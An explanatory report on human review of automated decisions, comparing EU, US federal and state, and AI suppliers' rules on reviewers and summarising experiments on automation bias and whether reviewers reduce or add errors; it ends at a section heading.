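The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III. Less than a month before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and the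 delay covers systems for employment, education and credit.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a developer has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Marta's employer could buy a ranking tool in 2029 that wasn't designed to meet Article 14, if another customer had it by November 2027. This gives developers a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the software.

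The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for AI in products where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. This power does not cover the Annex III systems that sort applicants and borrowers.

A related duty, in Article 4, already applies. It used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026, companies have instead had to take measures to support AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that offers Marta a reasonable course has probably complied, even if she learns little from it.

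Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout the delay, including to European employers that let software reject applicants. The AI Act might help Ana little even after 2027. Its entry on private health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, and a tool that decides claims does not clearly do either. Another entry covers tools that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide who may receive essential benefits and healthcare. Whether anyone had to oversee the prediction of a 14-day stay could therefore depend on whether her insurer was public or private.

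### Clinicians who must review a refusal

US health insurers work under an older and more specific rule. An insurer may check whether care is medically necessary, before or after treatment, which is called utilisation review. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, cites a survey in which 84 per cent of health insurers used AI or machine learning. Most of them used it for utilisation review or for approving treatment in advance.

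If Ana, who is 71, lived in the United States, she might well belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Before such a plan refuses care wholly or partly on grounds of medical necessity, a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" must review the request. Under the version of the rule that took effect for 2024, the reviewer needs expertise in a field of medicine appropriate to the service, but need not share the treating doctor's specialty. If Ana asks the plan to reconsider, the second reviewer must be a physician who took no part in the first decision.

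Refusing seven days in a rehabilitation clinic is a partial denial, so someone would have to review it. The reviewer could be a suitably qualified nurse or therapist, so an insurer could obey the rule fully while falsely stating in its brochure that "a doctor reviews every refusal".

A companion rule requires the plan to base its decision on factors that include Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history and functional status, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Ana's ability to climb stairs is part of her functional status, so the plan would have to consider it if it appeared in her records, even though the insurer's form had no field for it.

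In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the programme, published guidance on how these rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use software to help it decide, but it remains responsible for complying with the rules. In an example close to Ana's case, the agency says that software may predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but that prediction alone cannot justify ending the care. The plan has to reassess the patient's condition and find that she no longer meets the criteria. A plan also cannot refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances.

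California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by restricting the software itself. A tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or a licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The tool must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data, which rules out refusing Ana's last seven days merely because most patients her age go home after 14 days. State regulators may inspect the tool.

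Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually. Maryland's 2025 law resembles California's. Texas prohibited automated systems in 2025 from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". This could be the strictest of these laws if a court read "partly" to include a recommendation that a doctor then adopts.

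| Rule | Who must review | Decisions covered | What the reviewer or plan must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other appropriate health professional with relevant expertise | Full and partial denials | Coverage criteria, medical history, functional status, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes |
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician or a competent licensed professional | Denials, delays and modifications | The provider's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances |
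| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Denials | The individual case, using independent medical judgment and not solely someone else's recommendation |

All three rules concern decisions about medical necessity, and in practice they let insurers automate approvals, although California's sentence about who determines medical necessity could, read literally, cover approvals too. It is reasonable to have doctors focus on refusals, because a wrong refusal may keep a patient from recovering, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. This also avoids delaying the many requests that nobody disputes. But a refusal on other grounds, such as a missing form or a service that the policy excludes, can harm the patient just as much and may not need a clinician.

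None of the rules sets a minimum time for review. A medical director who signed three hundred refusals in a morning would meet the requirement about who reviews, but would almost certainly breach the one about what the reviewer must consider. An outsider can check a reviewer's licence much more easily than what the reviewer read, which is one reason patients have sued insurers over the quality of these reviews.

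State rules also don't cover everyone. ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" employers' health plans. States can still regulate the insurance that employers buy for their staff, but they have much less power over "self-insured" plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. Two Californians with the same injury, both refused coverage using the same software, can therefore have different rights to a doctor's review.

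Oliva proposes that states regulate the software as a product, instead of regulating the plan or the reviewer, and require its vendor to validate it before sale and monitor it afterwards. Monahan finds this remedy clever. Oliva expects that even sceptical courts would let such a law cover most plans other than self-insured ones, including Medicare Advantage plans. That seems optimistic for Medicare Advantage, because Medicare law has its own clause overriding most state regulation of those plans. Monahan also writes that coverage algorithms face "essentially no regulatory oversight". This is too strong for plans under the Medicare rule or SB 1120, but it fairly describes how little anyone tests the software before an insurer uses it.

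### Colorado's right to a second look

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. This year, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repealed and replaced it with a narrower law that applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. California's duties on automated decisions begin the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

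Colorado's new law covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It applies if software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Human review can take a decision outside the equivalent rules in the EU, the UK and California, but not in Colorado, however careful the review. Companies there still have a reason to pay for human review because the law makes it a separate duty.

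That duty arises after an adverse outcome. The person affected may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", and the deployer must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the statute, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
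- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The third condition in Colorado's definition is the most unusual because it excludes a reviewer who gives in to automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of that bias. Colorado's condition better describes what the applicant wants, but it is harder to prove because constant agreement with the software doesn't show whether a reviewer has given in.

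Suppose Marta's employer were in Colorado. She rejected 180 people with the help of a ranking, so each could request a review. If 40 did and each review took ten minutes, the total would be less than seven hours, and the employer would struggle to argue that this was commercially unreasonable. With 20,000 applicants, it might have a better case. So under this qualification, people are best protected when there are few reviews or the stakes are high.

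The attorney general's rules were meant to make this clearer. The law firm Seyfarth says the August draft required the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to conduct the review without the software's help. Under that independence requirement, Marta could not have reviewed her own list. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft also presumed that review was due after severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. The state issued a revised draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November, so these details may have changed.

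*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that, under the final rules, the state presumes that a software-generated rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer looked at it before or during that decision. Staney takes this to mean that employers must prove their human review was real, with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had and whether the recruiter could disagree. Such evidence would help, but the statute's test is whether the score mattered. The law would still apply to a recruiter who did a good review, reading every application closely and giving the score some real weight.

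Developers must also give deployers instructions for meaningful human review where it applies. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), these should include, as appropriate, a way to determine the reasoning and main factors behind an output in a specific case. Otherwise, a reviewer could have the authority to reverse a score of 62 without knowing how it was produced.

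The law has large gaps. It doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A developer could replace Marta's ranking with a two-line summary of each applicant, which might influence her just as strongly. The law would do almost nothing for Ana. It covers insurance claims, but deems many insurers compliant if they fall under an existing state statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination. It also exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, including health insurers, from nearly all its requirements except in employment.

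People entitled to a review may find it hard to insist on one, because only the attorney general can enforce the right and the law creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before facing action, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Businesses still consider the duties heavy. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations. The state kept the January date in that draft and offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw is right that such a statement gives companies nothing firm to plan on, and rejected applicants can't rely on it either.

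Unlike California, Colorado gives people no right to opt out of the software (DLA Piper, 2026). Because a Californian business can offer an appeal instead of the opt-out, many people in the two states may get similar protection, with a person reviewing their case after a refusal.

### What model suppliers require of their customers

Many deployers now build their tools on general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Each company publishes a usage policy, and a customer that breaks it can lose access. The table compares the versions that took effect in September 2025 (Anthropic), October 2025 (OpenAI) and December 2024 (Google). Suppliers revise these policies often, so a deployer has to check the current version.

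| Supplier | Fields named | Human role | Exemption for business-to-business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing, academic testing and admissions, journalism | A qualified professional reviews the content or decision before it becomes final | Yes, the requirement covers consumer-facing uses |
| OpenAI | Education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, migration, policing and others | Human review of high-stakes decisions | None stated |
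| Google | Employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance, social welfare | Human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm individual rights | None stated |

Anthropic's requirement appears to be the most demanding. The reviewer must be "a qualified professional in that field" and must act before the decision takes effect, so review on appeal would not be enough. Its insurance category includes claims processing and coverage decisions. But the requirement covers only consumer-facing uses, so it is unclear whether it would apply if a software company used the model to build a claims tool and sold it to Ana's insurer. The sale would be between businesses and only the insurer's staff would see the output, but the decision would be about Ana.

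OpenAI prohibits the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The phrase doesn't specify who should review, what they should look at or when. Google's term, "human supervision", is looser still. A manager who monitored weekly totals of refused claims could plausibly count as supervising the system, even if nobody looked at any individual claim. Neither term alone guarantees a review that would be meaningful under the ICO's draft guidance or Colorado's definition.

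Suppliers can monitor how customers use their models, and may detect that someone is asking a model to rank job applicants. But the requests they receive look the same whether Marta reads each application or clicks "approve" at the end of the hour. Unless the supplier asks for records or carries out an audit, it has to take the customer's word that she reads them.

### Can the applicant rely on the supplier's term?

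An applicant whom Marta rejected might discover that the ranking ran on a model whose supplier prohibits unreviewed hiring decisions. In most cases this would not give the applicant a claim. The policy is part of a contract between the supplier and the employer, and an outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that outsider a right. A term that protects people in general doesn't easily meet this test, and business contracts often expressly exclude third-party rights. The supplier may cut off an employer that breaks the rule, but it has no duty to the applicant to do so. The applicant can probably only report the employer, or use the policy as evidence that the employer had agreed to a human review and knew why it mattered.

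The terms can have more legal effect for the supplier. Colorado's law doesn't count a chatbot or similar system as automated decision-making technology if nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends it for high-stakes decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A policy that permits such uses with human review may not qualify, so a supplier that wanted to be sure of the exemption would have to ban them altogether. The AI Act contains a similar incentive, because under Article 25 a supplier that clearly forbids others to turn its system into a high-risk one has no duty to give them the documentation they would need.

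A total ban could therefore reduce the supplier's duties without stopping anyone from using the model. If Marta's employer ignored the ban, it would become responsible for a ranking tool with no right to an explanation of how the tool works, and Marta would have less information than before when overseeing it.

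## How well reviewers catch a machine's errors

Laws and supplier terms that require a human reviewer rely on the reviewer to notice when the machine is wrong. Reviewers do notice some errors, but they also overrule the machine when it is right. Review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The reviewer removes errors at the rate *e* × *h* and adds them at the rate (1 − *e*) × *f*, so review reduces the number of errors only if

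*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose an insurer's software makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 500 of them wrong. Its reviewers correct 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and override 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct ones. They fix 200 errors and create 285, so the insurer ends the month with 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than if it had no reviewers. A manager who saw only the 200 corrections would probably think the reviewers were helping.

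The reviewers do badly because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a low rate of false overrides produces many of them. If they catch 40 per cent of the errors, they reduce the total number of errors only by wrongly overriding fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs. More than half of their overrides must therefore be right, but in this example only 200 of 485 are.

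The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Several of the US rules on medical care require a clinician to review refusals but not approvals. If the 10,000 decisions were all refusals, each corrected error would restore care to a patient who needed it, and each false override would make the insurer pay for care a patient didn't need. Review would do more good than harm as long as a wrong refusal was at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrong approval. Most patients would put the ratio much higher, so an insurer could reasonably keep reviewers who increased its total number of errors.

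The formula also works only if someone can establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that many oversight tasks have no stable notion of a true, unbiased outcome, which makes it hard to tell whether a machine misled a reviewer. Marta's employer will never learn how the 180 applicants she rejected would have done the job. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, so their results apply better to decisions that resemble a diagnosis than to decisions about who deserves an interview.

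### What experts do with wrong advice

Two experiments with clinicians give figures for both *h* and *f*. Dratsch and colleagues published the older one in 2023. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting a category, but the experimenters had written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

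According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. In the formula's terms, the experienced group caught a little under half of the errors and turned about 18 per cent of the correct suggestions into errors. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, they would have made about as many errors as the fictitious product, and the inexperienced group roughly a quarter more than the product. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the product was simulated and failed so often. Still, every participant was a radiologist, so the result raises doubts about any rule that relies on a reviewer's qualifications.

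In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short invented cases. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, so *h* was 50 per cent and *f* about 16 per cent.

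If every rejection of a wrong recommendation counts as a correction, these participants cut the number of errors from 748 to 486. This was possible because the system was wrong more than half the time. If they rejected wrong and correct recommendations at the same rates with another system, they would add more errors than they removed whenever its error rate was below about 25 per cent. For example, if software was wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, their review would raise the number of errors to about 1,800.

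The rates would probably change with a better system, because people who watch software fail half the time learn to distrust it. The study was also a pilot, and it counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which slightly inflates both rates. Unlike most reviewers, the participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, which made their task easier. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

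Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the cases with planted errors was probably closer to 28 points.

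Reasons and sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from medical texts. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could change their own. In 48 cases, a physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

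Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages, so they can't prove that the citations caused the change. But an earlier trial with image-based explanations had a consistent result. *From model failure to system harm* reports that systematically biased AI reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and that the explanations did not significantly protect them. The AI Act and Colorado's law both give reviewers information meant to help them interpret an output and disagree when they should, but the same information may also lead them to drop a correct objection.

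In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold only 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a wrong judgment and 38 replaced a correct one. A time limit did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

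### When people and machines make the same mistake

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output may have made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in an estimated 55.8 per cent of consultations where they could see its suggestion and 38.8 per cent where they couldn't.

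The 17-point difference is roughly what one would expect from automation bias, though it was not statistically significant. A simpler explanation for the 38.8 per cent is that difficult cases mislead doctors and software alike. This is a particular weakness of review, because a second look helps most when the two parties fail on different cases, and a reviewer who works from the same record as the software will tend to miss the errors that anyone would make from it. Overall, the assistant did help the doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations when they could see its suggestions, against 62.3 per cent when they could not.

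Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. That is probably right, but the notes would also be similar if busy physicians had paid the chatbot little attention.

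### Reviewers who overrule good advice

Judges in Kentucky behaved very differently from the radiologists. In 2011 the state required them to consider a statistical risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) summarises the most extensive study of the change. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, but the rate of such releases rose only marginally, to 35 per cent, and then fell back toward its earlier level. The tool had no effect on racial disparities.

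The judges therefore departed from the tool's recommendation for at least 55 of every 100 defendants. This doesn't prove they were wrong, because a judge may reasonably want a stricter threshold than the tool's designers chose, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The evidence is also old and concerns a fairly simple tool. But it counts against the common assumption that people in authority will rubber-stamp whatever a computer recommends.

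Doctors also sometimes give software too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team at Harvard studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure, yet seeing its output did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they underweighted it. Rajpurkar calls this "automation neglect". The output helped when the model was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the model was uncertain.

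Both failures can occur in the same people, as they did among the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's pilot. Those participants lacked a good way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If an employer tells such reviewers to be more sceptical, they will override more often, which raises both *h* and *f*. If most outputs are correct, the increase in *f* may do more harm than the increase in *h* does good. Reviewers need better information or more skill to raise *h* without raising *f*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 in which accuracy ratings shown beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

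### Person and machine against the machine alone

Most medical trials of AI compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, which helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software. A company adding a reviewer to software that already makes decisions needs to know whether the reviewer and software together do better than the software alone. Green and Chen's experiment shows how the answers to these two questions can differ.

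The researchers trained a risk assessment tool on the records of 47,141 US defendants whom courts had released before trial. In 2018 they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 554 of them. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. About half of the participants also saw the tool's estimate. Because all the defendants had been released, the researchers could check the answers against what happened.

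For each estimate, participants scored one minus the squared difference between the probability they gave and the actual outcome. For a defendant who caused no trouble, an estimate of 0 per cent scored 1 and an estimate of 50 per cent scored 0.75. A false positive was a defendant who caused no trouble but whose estimate was above 50 per cent.

| Who made the estimate | Average score | False positive rate |
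|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the tool's estimates improved participants' own, but most participants still did worse than the tool. Over their 25 defendants, 64.1 per cent of those who saw its estimates scored lower than it did, and only 23.7 per cent scored higher. The ten participants who said they had simply followed the tool had the highest average score of any group. Participants also couldn't tell how well they or the tool were doing. Those who expressed more confidence in their estimates scored lower, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the defendants they had seen.

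The participants were laypeople who earned about $3.50 each, and Green and Chen are careful not to treat them as judges. The profiles contained only the five facts the tool used plus the defendant's race and gender, so the participants had almost nothing to add. A judge can hear from a lawyer that the defendant missed a court date because he was in hospital. The experiment is a fair model of a reviewer who has no more information than the software uses, as Marta would be if her screen showed only names and scores.

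A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, suggests that the pattern is common. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating content. Teams beat both the people and the AI when the people alone were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

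These results mostly predate today's language models, and the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But trials since then have not found a reliable gain over the machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources, so the physicians who had access to it would have done better to copy its answers.

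In later trials, physicians gained more from the software but still did not clearly outperform it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of these trials. In the first, from 2025, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on decisions about patient care, but physicians using it took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In the second, described in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but again did not automatically outperform the AI alone. In Chanda's dermatology study, the system's answers raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, correcting 110 mistakes and introducing 23, but the physicians still did not exceed the system's accuracy.

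GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably have a larger lead on the same written cases. But written cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded what matters. A physician in a clinic has to do that work as well as reason from the findings. The trials are therefore good evidence that a reviewer adds little by rereading a complete file, but we can't infer much from them about a reviewer who can find out something new.

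### Whether overseers correct discrimination

People often want human oversight to catch unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, tested whether it does with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. If oversight worked as intended, they should have rejected the biased system's advice more often than the fair system's.

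EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own account of the project, says the professionals overseeing the AI were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. A "fair" system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), says the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both accounts can be true if the overseers gave either system modest weight and relied mainly on their own preferences, including prejudiced ones.

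The reviewers' poor results are unsurprising, because discrimination is usually visible only across many decisions, such as in a lower approval rate for women than for men with similar incomes. Someone who reads one application at a time can't see that pattern. An employee who monitors totals has a better chance of finding it than one who approves each decision.

Reviewers can also add unfairness. In Green and Chen's experiment, the tool's estimates were well calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the defendants it rated at 30 per cent broke the terms of their release. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's usual guess, it influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9 per cent more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants raised the risk above the tool's estimate for 30 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones. Part of the reason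 seems to be that participants added risk for a long list of prior arrests, which was more common among the black defendants, although the tool had already counted it.

### When the machine is rarely wrong

As software improves, the same reviewers become less useful and then harmful. In the insurer's example, reviewers correct 40 per cent of wrong outputs and override 3 per cent of correct ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 decisions by systems of different quality.

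| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors without review | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

If a system makes errors in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, the reviewers can wrongly overrule at most about one in 250 correct outputs before they introduce more errors than they remove.

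People adapt to a reliable system, so *f* would probably fall as the software improved. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a system that gave a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its prediction in 32 readings, 12 of which met a strict definition of harm from adopting the system's error. They improved more often than they got worse. But the trial again compares pathologists who had the system with pathologists who didn't. This supports using the system to help pathologists, but doesn't establish that the pathologists reduced the system's own errors.

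Whatever makes reviewers leave correct outputs alone also makes them miss wrong ones. Someone who has approved 99 sound refusals has little reason to suspect the hundredth. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Experience with a system's mistakes may not help much either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have discovered from the treatment results that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this when it contradicted the AI.

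Recchia and colleagues looked more directly at what happens when the overseer has less knowledge than the model. They told participants that a GPT-4 model was usually but not always right, and had them judge its answers to questions outside their expertise. In one study, participants could research the answers online, and afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

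Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working without it. Much of that success could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and the researchers expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

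This is convincing for general knowledge, but a reviewer may also know things about the particular case. However good the model is, it can't account for Ana's stairs if the form doesn't mention them, whereas a nurse who telephoned her could. So the case for review will depend more and more on giving reviewers facts the software lacks, and less on their ability to reason better from the same facts.

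### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In a paper published in 2021, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. They make faulty or controversial tools seem safe to adopt, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

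Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a public agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review this justification, and democratic bodies should have to approve it. A state that wanted to use a risk score for bail would then have to test whether judges made better decisions with it, and could no longer rely on judges having the final say.

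His claim that people can't do the job is somewhat too strong. Reviewers in these experiments caught about 20 to 65 per cent of errors, even though many of them had little time, little training or no independent information. The judges in Kentucky were also able to resist a tool. The fair conclusion is that nobody should assume a particular reviewer reduces errors until someone has measured it.

The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because no experiment can show which tools an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise human review. There is some direct support for it, though, as Green and Chen found that many proponents defended risk assessments on the grounds that judges make the final decision and can tell when to rely on the tool, which is the reasoning Green criticises.

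Gaube and colleagues accept much of this evidence, including that oversight can introduce errors and biases, but they want to improve oversight rather than replace it. They distinguish three levels of ambition: a person takes over when the system fails, detects its errors, or works with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The evidence on teams counts most against the third, and a reviewer who achieves only the first or second might still be worth having. This is a useful correction to studies that treat anything short of beating the machine as failure. But Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, reviewers who fixed 200 errors and created 285 would fail at error detection too, unless the errors they fixed were worse than those they created.

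Another reply is that an agency that learned its caseworkers caught only 40 per cent of the errors might dismiss them and keep the software. If the software was wrong 20 per cent of the time, errors would rise from 1,440 to 2,000 in every 10,000 cases. Green could answer that nobody should use software that bad to decide on benefits, and that the caseworkers' modest success makes it look tolerable. Both points are right. Green's argument is a good reason to demand evidence before an agency buys a tool, but a poor reason to dismiss the caseworkers of an agency that already uses one.

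Review can also be justified for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving an affected person a hearing. Green's critique leaves these reasons largely intact, but they aren't evidence that reviewers catch errors. If Ana's insurer has never compared its reviewers' decisions with the right ones, neither the insurer nor anyone who reads its brochure knows whether the reviewers caught more wrong refusals than they missed.

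## What a reviewer needs to do the job

Most reviewers in these experiments had a machine's answer, a short file and a few minutes. Their error rates partly reflect those conditions, which an employer can change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argued on conceptual rather than experimental grounds that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an automated system only with the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for the result, and an effective overseer must also want to do the job properly. How much of each condition is enough depends on the decision, and Sterz and colleagues leave that question open.

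### Four conditions, applied to one doctor

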